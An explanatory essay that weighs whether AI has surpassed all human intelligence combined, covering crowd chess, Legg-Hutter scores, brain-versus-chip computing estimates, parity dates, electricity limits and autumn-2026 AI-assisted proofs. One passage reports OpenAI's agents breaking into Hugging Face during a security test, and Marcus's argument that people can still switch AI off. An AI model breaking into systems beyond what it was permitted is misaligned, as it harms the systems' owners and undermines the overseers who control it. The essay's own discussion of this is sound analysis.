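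The crowd played much better than this result suggests. On the tenth move, Irina Krush, the 15-year-old American women's champion, found a reply that no one had played in any recorded game, and 53 per cent of voters chose it. She then kept a running tree of possible continuations, adding other people's suggestions and the refutations of them. Strong players began to send her their ideas, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game.

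Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters. Both crowds chose their moves by voting, but the later one had more time, recognised advisers and a shared record of its analysis. The comparison is rough, since the players and opponents differed. Still, it suggests that people "as now organised" can perform far below people "better organised", even when their only task is chess.

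The match was also not quite a contest between one person and humanity, because Kasparov was the strongest player alive and the crowd did not include him. Under the best-individual rule, humanity's score at chess in 1999 was Kasparov's own, so he could not have surpassed it. He also consulted two other players, and the crowd had help from grandmasters and chess programs.

About a hundred people together produced a mathematical proof that even one of the world's best mathematicians could not plausibly have written alone in a working life. It shows that mathematicians have a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of symmetry, somewhat as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers, most of them published between 1955 and 2004.

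The proof could grow in this way because other mathematicians could rely on a finished part without repeating the work. A good chess move gives no lasting benefit if the next one is a blunder. The mathematicians' cooperation was not ideal, however. Leading figures announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, although one long section was missing until two mathematicians published it in 2004.

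Individual ability therefore does not convert into group ability at a single rate, so anyone estimating humanity's combined intelligence has to specify which tasks the estimate covers.

### A universal measure, for one agent at a time

Legg and Hutter tried to cover all tasks at once. They describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is whatever supplies them, such as a game of chess or a maze. The measure is a weighted sum of the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

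Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

In this formula:

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 5 bits to describe has a weight of 1/32, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. A specialist machine that plays a 20-bit game perfectly and earns nothing elsewhere therefore scores about 0.000001. A simple learner that earns a tenth of the possible reward in a single 5-bit environment scores about 0.003, more than 3,000 times as much. By this reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at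 chess in 1997, below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

They give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows the principle will do well on average under this weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. The weighting is also doubtful in practice, because it gives very complex problems almost no weight, and many problems people care about, such as curing a disease, may be very complex. No one can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment.

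The measure is attractive for comparing machines with humanity because it ignores what goes on inside an agent, so a person, a computer or a whole civilisation could in principle have a score. But the formula requires a single agent that chooses one action at a time, which humanity is not. To score humanity, someone would first have to specify how eight billion people choose a joint action. They might vote, as Kasparov's opponents did, leave the choice to a committee, or defer to whoever knows the subject best. Each procedure makes humanity a different agent with a different score.

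Legg and Hutter's formula can rank these versions of humanity, but it does not determine which of them counts as humanity. Choosing the highest-scoring version would amount to using the ideal rule, with the same difficulties. Adding up individual scores fails here for the same reason as before. No agent can score above 1, because the environments' weights sum to no more than 1, but the scores of billions of people could easily add up to more.

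The formula also leaves out time. It counts rewards over a series of turns, regardless of how long each turn takes. A civilisation that needed ten years of debate for every move could score as highly as a machine that made the same moves in an afternoon. That difference in speed may be the most important one when comparing AI with humanity.

### Many dimensions, and no single ladder

Some critics object that any attempt to add up human intelligence is misguided, because intelligence is not one quantity even in a single person. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, a reply to the claims of July 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that "intelligence is multidimensional". AI has made a lot of progress on some dimensions and much less on others, so he doubts there will ever be one moment that later generations recognise as the singularity.

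In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that human intelligence is inseparable from having a living body with needs, whereas a language model has no body and no stake in anything. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is very bad at others that any child can do. They write that there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing, so asking which is more intelligent makes no sense.

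The invented scores show that when there are several dimensions, the winner can depend on how they are weighted. If the three tests count equally, the AI beats the group as now organised by 180 to 160. If bridge design counts six times as much as each of the other tests, the group wins by 385 to 380. The scores don't determine how much bridge design should count.

But a comparison does not always need weights. If one side does at least as well as the other on every task and better on at least one, it has the higher total under any set of positive weights. Mathematicians call this dominance. In the table, the AI dominates the best individual, so people who accept that benchmark don't have to decide how to weigh mathematics against bridge design.

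Good's definition already uses dominance, since his machine surpasses any person in *all* intellectual activities, which requires no common scale. Much of Riemer and Peter's argument does not count against dominance. They are probably right that a model and a person arrive at their answers in very different ways, but when they say that AI exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others, they are comparing the two task by task, and dominance requires no other kind of comparison.

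The drawback of this reply is that losing on a single task is enough to prevent dominance. An AI that outdid humanity in every science but could not tell when milk had gone off would not qualify. Most people would consider that failure too trivial to count, and would require dominance only on the tasks that matter. But someone then has to decide which tasks matter, and people may disagree about that for some of the same reasons they disagreed about weights. This is still an improvement, because people who disagree about how much physics is worth compared with medicine can often agree that both belong on the list.

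Dominance removes the need to add scores across tasks, but it still requires a way to combine people. The AI has to beat some human score on each task, and that score depends on which of the four rules applies. The difficulty of saying what humanity can do on even one task is therefore a more serious problem for the combined threshold than the objection that intelligence has many dimensions.

### What a usable test would need

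A test of the combined threshold would have to specify the tasks, the human side and the scoring rule before anyone saw the results.

Some tasks should reward one brilliant person and others a large team, since a list of only one kind would favour one side. The tasks should also be hard enough that at least one side fails some of them, because two perfect scores would not show which side is more capable. Their solutions should be easy to check even when they are hard to find, as with a formal proof or a design that engineers can build and load until it breaks. The problems also have to be new, because the scientific literature used to train a system may already contain the answers to old ones.

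The test has to fix how many people take part, who they are, how they organise themselves, how much time and money they have, and which tools they may use. Those tools cannot include the AI itself. Eight billion people cannot all take part, so a sample has to represent them.

Repeating the test with groups of different sizes would show how far a sample can be trusted. Suppose 10 people solve 40 of the problems, 100 people solve 55, 1,000 solve 60 and 10,000 solve 61. Adding people has almost stopped helping, so an AI that solves 90 probably surpasses any number of people organised in that way. If the groups instead solve 20, 40, 60 and 80, the AI's score is weak evidence, because a group of 100,000 might beat it. In either case, people might do better if organised differently, so the test could support a claim about the best human organisation anyone has tried, but not about the ideal one.

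The choice of time limit also matters. If both sides get the same number of working hours, the AI can't benefit from its speed and its copies, which may be its main advantages. Giving both sides the same number of calendar months is a better way to find out what each can achieve. A spending limit would test whether AI can do the work more cheaply.

The scoring rule has to specify what counts as success on each task and how to combine results across tasks. The score on a single task might be the number of problems solved or the difficulty of the hardest one solved, and the rule should set a penalty for wrong answers. Across tasks, the AI might have to win every task or only have the higher total. An examiner who chose between these options after seeing the results could often reach whichever verdict they preferred.

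Such a test would be slow and very expensive. Large teams show their advantage on problems that take years, and by the time the humans finished, the developer would probably have replaced the AI several times. Some writers understandably prefer to compare the computing power of brains and chips, which has a unit of measurement.

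## Comparing the computing power of all brains and all AI chips

Operations per second can be added together, even though intelligence may not be. Two chips that each perform a billion operations a second perform two billion in total, whether or not they work on the same problem. This is why computing power is the only measure on which anyone has given a definite number for the threshold of all human intelligence combined. Kurzweil gave one in *The Singularity Is Near*, using calculations per second (cps). AI researchers usually use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where a floating-point operation is a piece of arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part. The two units differ slightly, but by much less than the estimates do.

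### Kurzweil's date of 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from parts whose work engineers could already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a computer would need about 10^9 instructions a second to detect edges and movement as well as the human retina does. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retinal neurons that do this job, which gives roughly 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. Scaling up from a program that locates sounds also gave 10^14, and scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum gave 10^15. Kurzweil used 10^16 to be cautious. He thought that a detailed model of every connection between neurons would need about 10^19, but that this detail would be necessary only for copying a particular person's mind.

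The rest of the calculation is multiplication:

1. Ten billion people with 10^16 cps each have 10^26 cps in total.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps.
3. By then the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
4. The computers that people build in one year will therefore perform about 10^26 cps, as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil writes that this state of computing "will not represent the Singularity", because it does not yet amount to a profound expansion of human intelligence. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 cps in the mid-2040s. If annual spending is still $1 trillion, each year's new computers will then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined, so he sets the date of the singularity at 2045.

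AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) points out that nothing in the calculation singles out a factor of a billion. That factor might give an upper bound, a date by which something disruptive should already have happened, but it is unclear why machines that matched all of humanity in the early 2030s would not disrupt life sooner. The criticism is correct, and it matters because requiring a factor of a billion adds more than a decade to the date. At Kurzweil's own growth rate, a factor of a thousand would give a date of about 2036.

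AI Impacts also objects that he compares one year's production of computers with the whole stock of living brains. The error is minor because, if production doubles every year and no computer wears out, all existing computers add up to only twice the latest year's output (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). AI Impacts accepts that annual production and the total stock of computers are probably similar in practice.

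The growth rate is a bigger problem. If $1,000 buys 10^17 cps in the early 2030s and 10^26 in the mid-2040s, computing per dollar has to rise almost fivefold every year. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that computing per dollar doubles about every 16 months. At that pace, that billionfold increase would take 40 years.

Kurzweil had expected growth to speed up. In 2005 he believed that computing per dollar was already doubling every year, and an appendix to his book that year, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, fits his double exponential to the record of past computers. On this curve, $1,000 buys 10^26 cps in about 2049, slightly later than in the main text. The curve also implies that computing per dollar would rise about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil's 2024 figure for the actual rise is 11,200-fold, a level the curve had reached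 by 2019. He still writes that "we have kept on schedule". A four-year lag after two decades is respectable for a forecast, but the doubling time has lengthened, and the forecast was based on it shortening.

Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps the date of 2045 but redefines the singularity as people merging with AI, by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud to extend their minds "many millions-fold". This compares an enhanced person with an unenhanced one, whereas the 2005 calculation compared the world's computers with the world's brains. He has also lowered his estimate for a single brain to 10^14. The lower estimate and the smaller factor should both bring the date forward, and slower growth should push it back. Perhaps these changes cancel out, but the date probably depends little on the calculation, since it stayed the same when the inputs changed a hundredfold or more.

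### How much computing would match one brain

Joseph Carlsmith made a much more careful estimate in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task as well as a human brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. One scales up from parts of the brain that engineers can imitate, as Moravec did. Others draw on the brain's energy use and on how much information its cells exchange.

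Carlsmith based his main range on the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. Each synapse carries an average of between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and a computer might need between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10^21.

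Kurzweil's cautious estimate of 10^16 falls inside this range. His figure of 10^19 is far above it, partly because he assumed that every connection is active at least a hundred times a second.

### How much AI computing exists

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, measures the world's AI chips in "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so by Carlsmith's central estimate one H100 has as much computing power as two brains. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

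Epoch's figures for total AI computing power in 2026 differ. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put it at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch's July estimate that the largest data centres held 12 million, or about 27 per cent of all AI computing in use. That implies a total of 44 million, and two months of growth cannot explain the difference. A starting point of 30 million in the middle of 2026 is a reasonable compromise, and is close to the figure of about 29 million that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, implies for that date. Using either of Epoch's figures instead would move the dates below by about five months.

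Thirty million H100s perform 6 × 10^22 operations a second. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Growth may be slowing. The computing power chip makers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

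### The date of parity

Let H be the computing power of all human brains, A that of all AI chips today, and g the factor by which A grows each year. After t years the chips have A·g^t. Setting this equal to H and taking logarithms gives

years to parity = ln(H / A) / ln(g).

The world has about 8.3 billion people. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, H is 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, or 138 times A. If A grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, it matches H after ln 138 / ln 2.6 = 5.2 years, in the second half of 2031.

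The table repeats this for Carlsmith's low and high estimates. It also shows a slower growth rate of 2.25, from the *Compute Forecast*, and a faster one of 3.3, which Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives as the yearly average since 2022.

| FLOP/s per brain | All brains | All brains ÷ all AI chips | Parity at 2.25× a year | Parity at 2.6× a year | Parity at 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
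| 10^13 (low) | 8.3 × 10^22 | 1.4 | late 2026 | late 2026 | late 2026 |
| 10^15 (central) | 8.3 × 10^24 | 138 | 2032 | 2031 | 2030 |
| 10^17 (high) | 8.3 × 10^26 | 14,000 | 2038 | 2036 | 2034 |

The low and high estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand, but if computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, this moves the date by less than ten years, or about 2.4 years for each factor of ten. Kurzweil made the same point in 2005, when he calculated that underestimating the brain's computing power a thousandfold would delay his singularity by only about eight years. The choice of estimate has little effect on the date as long as the growth continues, so the growth rate deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets.

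With Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 per brain, AI chips would match all human brains in early 2034. His forecast for this step has therefore held up fairly well, although he was counting all computers and Epoch counts only AI chips. Reaching his extra factor of a billion would take almost another 22 years, even if capacity kept growing 2.6-fold every year until the middle of the century. The central date is also close to Musk's forecast of 2030 or 2031 for AI smarter than all of humanity, but he did not say how he would measure this, so the agreement means little.

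### Why equal computing is not equal intelligence

Using the low estimate, the total computing power of AI chips passes that of all human brains around the end of 2026, but nobody would notice. Adding up the computing power of brains is another way of adding up individual scores, and it has the same faults.

A raw count of calculations can mean little, as an example from Kurzweil shows. The atoms in a kilogram of rock constantly change state, which he calculates amounts to about 10^42 calculations a second. All human brains together perform only one ten-trillionth as many, even at 10^19 per brain. The rock's calculations aren't useful because nobody has organised them for a purpose.

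The brains of the 8.9 million researchers in UNESCO's count have a combined computing power of about 9 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the central estimate. The world's AI chips already have nearly seven times that, but they can't yet replace every researcher, so research must require more than computing power.

Kurzweil knew that software was the harder part. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. AI Impacts replies that he never shows this progress would be fast enough to keep up with the hardware. Developers have since built language models without copying the brain in any detail, so they did not have to wait for neuroscience. But this also means that one cannot calculate from chips alone when the software will be good enough.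 Depending on whether its algorithms are better or worse than the brain's, AI could surpass humanity long before AI chips match the computing power of all human brains, or might still not have done so long afterwards.

Current software seems worse than brains at learning. A child masters a language after hearing perhaps a hundred million words, while developers train large models on trillions. A brain also keeps learning as it works, whereas most models stay fixed once training ends. Developers therefore have to divide their chips between training new models and running finished ones. But they need to train a model only once, no matter how many copies they run. It is hard to say whether brains or AI software benefit more from an equal amount of computing.

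AI compares less favourably with human brains on memory than on speed. Kurzweil estimated that a person's working knowledge takes up about 10^13 bits. An H100, which has the speed of two brains, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, or 6.4 × 10^11 bits, about a sixteenth of that amount. All human brains together have more than 4,000 times the memory of 30 million such chips, compared with 138 times the speed. The memory figure is only rough, because newer chips have somewhat more memory for their speed and data centres can store far more on slower drives. People's memories also overlap heavily, as do those of identical models.

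The speed at which a system moves information between its parts can also limit its performance. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore measures the brain in "traversed edges per second" (TEPS), the rate at which signals pass along the links of a network. It estimates that the brain performs between about 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 TEPS, at most roughly ten times the performance of supercomputers in the mid-2010s. This range is much narrower than Carlsmith's, but it also depends on assumptions about what counts as a link and a signal.

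The choice of measure also affects growth rates. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares chips by how much work they can do for AI agents, which depends on memory and connections between chips as well as speed. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the same year that peak operations grew 2.6-fold. Growth of 4.6-fold a year would bring parity at the central estimate forward to 2029, but this rate can't properly be used in the formula because no one has worked out how a brain would score on the same measure.

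Kurzweil assumed that machines would always run at peak capacity, while people leave much of theirs unused. He was right about people, who sleep for a third of their lives and spend little of the rest on hard problems, but he overestimated how fully machines are used. Epoch AI counts chips at their specified speeds and includes some that buyers have received but not yet switched on. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian news article on Li's index, reports that when Epoch tested its estimates on a real model, Nvidia's GB300 chips handled only about half the expected work. Halving the AI total would delay parity by about nine months, so this matters much less than the uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

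The chips also have many owners, and You points out that the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing. So at parity, no single AI system would have close to humanity's computing power. This would matter a great deal to someone who expects one machine to surpass humanity, but little to someone who expects many companies' systems to do so together.

### The electricity it would take

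A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so all 8.3 billion human brains use roughly 166 gigawatts. AI chips need far more power for the same amount of computing, at least at the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a power demand of over 10 gigawatts for the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch had counted by January. Matching all human brains would take 4.15 billion H100-equivalents, and at the same efficiency the chips alone would draw about 2,800 gigawatts. Data centres use roughly twice as much power as the chips inside them, which brings the total to about one and a half times the world's electricity generation.

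The International Energy Agency expects nothing close to that. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports the agency's estimate that data centres of all kinds have 120 gigawatts of capacity and will add another 120 by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. If all 240 gigawatts served AI and half of that power reached the chips, they would have to do about 23 times as much computing per watt as the stock Epoch counted in January to reach parity. Chips become more efficient with each generation, but that would be a very large improvement in about five years. Power stations and transmission lines also take years to build, and the agency regards the grid as a significant bottleneck.

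The central date of 2031 is therefore more likely to be too early than too late. Electricity hardly affects the low estimate, because parity would need only about 55 gigawatts, and the world's AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At the high estimate, parity would need a hundred times as much electricity as at the central one. Capacity could not keep growing 2.6-fold a year until 2036 without chips that use far less energy per operation than any on sale today.

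## Which thresholds had been crossed by late 2026

On the central estimate, AI chips will not match the computing power of all human brains until the 2030s. Several people who run AI companies have nevertheless said that the singularity has already begun.

### The claims and the replies

On 23 February 2025 Musk wrote, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June, Altman wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The mathematician Klainerman (2026) quotes both men in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and takes the horizon to mean a point of no return, which AI would pass once it could improve itself without people. He also notes that Altman claims rather less than that. Altman describes AI that helps researchers build better AI as an early form of recursive self-improvement, different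 from a system that rewrites itself alone.

In January 2026 Musk wrote that "we have entered the Singularity". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a weaker claim in May when he said that humanity stood at the "foothills of the singularity", which implies that most of the change is still ahead. In July Altman said on a podcast that the singularity had arrived. Reports differ on when Musk made his claim. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* dates a post by him to a few weeks before Altman's remark, whereas Marcus points to the one in January and traces similar claims by Musk back to 2017.

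Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". He gave little argument, although the dismissal does go against his commercial interest in excitement about AI. Marcus answered more fully. He complained that none of the executives had defined the term, then went through several definitions and found that AI met none of them. For instance, people have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil expects them to. Marcus also argues that technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, but Marcus points out that a person had started the test and that a physical firewall would have stopped it. He adds that greed is the main reason people don't switch AI off, which weakens his point, because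 an off switch gives people little control if nobody is willing to use it.

Bostrom told Business Insider that it might be impossible to know when the singularity had begun, just as a traveller who crosses a black hole's horizon notices nothing. If so, Altman's claim is compatible with an ordinary-looking world, but nothing people noticed in July 2026 could be evidence for it. Bostrom was more definite about the technology, saying that he saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but that current systems cannot keep learning as they work. He compared using one to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

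The Week also quotes the technology executive Robert Szczerba, who concedes that Altman may be right about a "gentler singularity" that steadily reshapes work and research, but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle. If steady reshaping were enough to qualify as a singularity, the spread of electricity would also qualify.

These replies all date from the summer, before the year's most impressive results. On 28 November, *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) made a new case that the singularity had arrived. Bauschard argues that AI now produces new knowledge and that some of it helps to build better AI. He considers this loop the original meaning of the word, though it appears only in Good's argument and not in Ulam's sentence. Most of his evidence comes from mathematics, so the status of those results affects whether several of the definitions have been met.

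### The proofs of autumn 2026

The most famous of them concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers thin out among the whole numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros lie on one line, except for a well-understood set called the trivial zeros.

In August, Anthropic described asking an unreleased version of its model Claude to attempt a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Claude failed, but it raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeta function's zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic called this an "unintended byproduct" of the request.

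On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed a statement that the theorem and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in it.

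A machine-checked proof can fail in three main ways. The checking program may have a bug, the code may prove an easier statement than the famous one, or it may contain a hidden assumption. The last danger is real because Lean lets a mathematician write the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains. The reviewers looked for all three:

- They ran several independently written checkers. Mint reports that two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.
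- They used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib had already defined it.
- Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes his log, which covers all 175,187 modules of the code.

Approval by Lean's checker is a reason to trust a language model's proof because the checker is not itself a language model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that models such as Claude are fuzzy and statistical, while Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules literally. An error would have to get past several such programs, so there is little reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

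Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann Hypothesis proof that Claude worked out, and that his own account of them "might make zero sense". On 25 November an Anthropic team cut the proof to 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of its first length, which should make it easier to understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that Clay has moved the problem from its "Unsolved" list to its "Active" one, though it credits the proof to the wrong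 mathematician.

Other results from these months are less well established. OpenAI announced on 8 September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of Clay's seven prize problems, in a version where an outside force drives the fluid. The solution is a flow for which the equations blow up, forming a mathematical singularity. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said only that the problem "may" have been resolved, and noted that mathematicians and AI models had worked on it together. In October OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts. Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct, but objects that outsiders have to check them.

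| Result | Who announced it | Standing by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude | Several independent computer checks; no full human understanding |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI | Less firmly verified than the Riemann proof |
| Faster multiplication of very large matrices | OpenAI | Outside mathematicians have written up the argument and extended it |
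| VP is not VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | Anthropic and OpenAI, five hours apart | Rival claims by the two laboratories |
| Six papers by Google's Cogentic agents | Google | No outside check by 28 November |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Reported as Claude's work | Verified code for a theorem people had already proved |

### Growth

None of this has shown up in the economic data. In the Stanford economists' July readings, output and productivity growth were neutral. Growth in AI chip production has slowed since 2023, whereas explosive growth would require it to speed up.

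Marcus's economic evidence is that large employers that had boasted of replacing staff with AI are hiring again. He is right that this counts against the grander claims about automation. It is weaker evidence against runaway growth, because in Nordhaus's simulation the whole labour force stays in work and wages rise sharply after the take-off. Strong hiring could therefore come just before a growth explosion or during one.

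Bauschard sees acceleration in the fact that only three months separated Claude's partial result on the Riemann zeros from the full proof, which he calls the "real headline". But the two results are not measurements of the same quantity. A bound of 67.2 per cent does not mean that Claude was two-thirds of the way to a proof, and Anthropic had said in August that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to one. Mathematicians working without computers have also sometimes moved quickly from a partial result to a full one once they found the right idea. Showing acceleration would require a long series of problems whose difficulty people had rated before AI attempted them.

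### Foresight

The Riemann proof surprised forecasters. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some had expected the problem to stand until 2035. In October 2026, a month before the proof, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested that people and AI together might solve it by 2050.

Other forecasters have expected progress too soon. Musk, for example, expected AI to surpass every individual human by the end of 2025. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, made a better forecast that July, when he predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman called this prediction irresponsible in October. The prediction about proofs now looks reasonable, but whether AI will propose new definitions is still an open question.

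A failure of prediction in Vinge's sense would have to be much more general. If a forecaster gave the Riemann hypothesis a 5 per cent chance of being settled in 2026 and it was settled, the squared error on that question would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is a very poor score. But if the same person averaged 0.16 on 99 other questions, the overall score would still be 0.167, well below the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50 per cent. One shock, however famous, barely affects the average. The misses in mathematics suggest that experts have become poor at predicting a field where AI is advancing quickly. Such a failure could spread to other fields, but nobody has shown that it has.

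### Machines improving machines

AI systems already improve parts of themselves. Klainerman describes three levels of this. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but people had fixed its learning method. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming problems, and some of these changes make it better at improving itself further. AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, proposes improvements to algorithms, including algorithms its developers use to train the language model it runs on.

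He does not think these come close to a self-sustaining process, and he compares them to seventy years of attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals. Biologists have built many of the parts, but they have found it far harder to get the parts to sustain one another. He argues that AI researchers have likewise improved components under human direction without producing a system that can continue on its own.

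The comparison illustrates the difference between parts and a working whole well, but it exaggerates how much AI has to do from scratch. A chemist trying to make a cell has no running process to start from, whereas AI research is already running with people in every role, and machines can take over one role at a time while the rest continue. An explosion also doesn't require people to leave altogether, because the return could stay above 1 while they still did some of the work, provided they did not hold up the rest.

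Klainerman also asks what "loss function" (the error that training reduces) could have led anyone to calculus or quantum mechanics, since present systems improve against goals that people set, such as predicting the next word. This objection is serious if better AI needs conceptual breakthroughs of that kind. But Hanson's evidence that innovation consists mostly of many small advances weakens it, because these systems are good at searching for small advances when there is a clear measure of success.

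The available figures measure how much work AI does better than they measure how much faster progress has become. Anthropic reports that its models wrote about 80 per cent of its new code in May 2026. Suppose that writing code used to take half of a researcher's time, and that AI now does four-fifths of that work instantly. The researcher needs 60 per cent of the old time and works about 1.7 times as fast. If AI wrote all the code, the researcher would work twice as fast, and any further gain would have to come from speeding up the other half of the work, which includes choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. AI's share of the code can therefore approach 100 per cent without an intelligence explosion. Stronger evidence of an explosion would be that Anthropic's models were improving faster because AI was doing more of the work, and not because the company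 had bought more chips and hired more people.

Bauschard's best example of new knowledge that might feed back into AI is OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication. Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is the basic operation of modern AI. The number of operations the best possible method needs grows roughly as n^ω, where n is the width of the grid. Mathematicians had known that ω is at most about 2.37, and the new proof lowers that bound to 2.25. For a grid 10,000 wide, the difference would reduce the number of operations by a factor of about three if everything else were equal. But the methods behind the earlier records have so much overhead that no one uses them on real computers, and lowering the bound on ω does not necessarily reduce that overhead, so the proof may not speed up any AI system even if it is great mathematics.

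### Better than any one person

A single clear failure is enough to keep AI short of Good's standard, and critics easily find one. Bostrom's recruit forgets everything overnight, which no competent employee does. Klainerman points to invented facts and references that a model presents with an expert's confidence. Marcus lists ten things, from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, that an AI as good as the best human should be able to do. By his count in the summer, AI could do at most two.

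That count may already need revising. One of the ten tasks in the bet was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that by November Claude had done this for the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem, in eleven days and about 14 million lines of Lean. The task covers arbitrary proofs and this is only one, though it is among the hardest anyone could have chosen.

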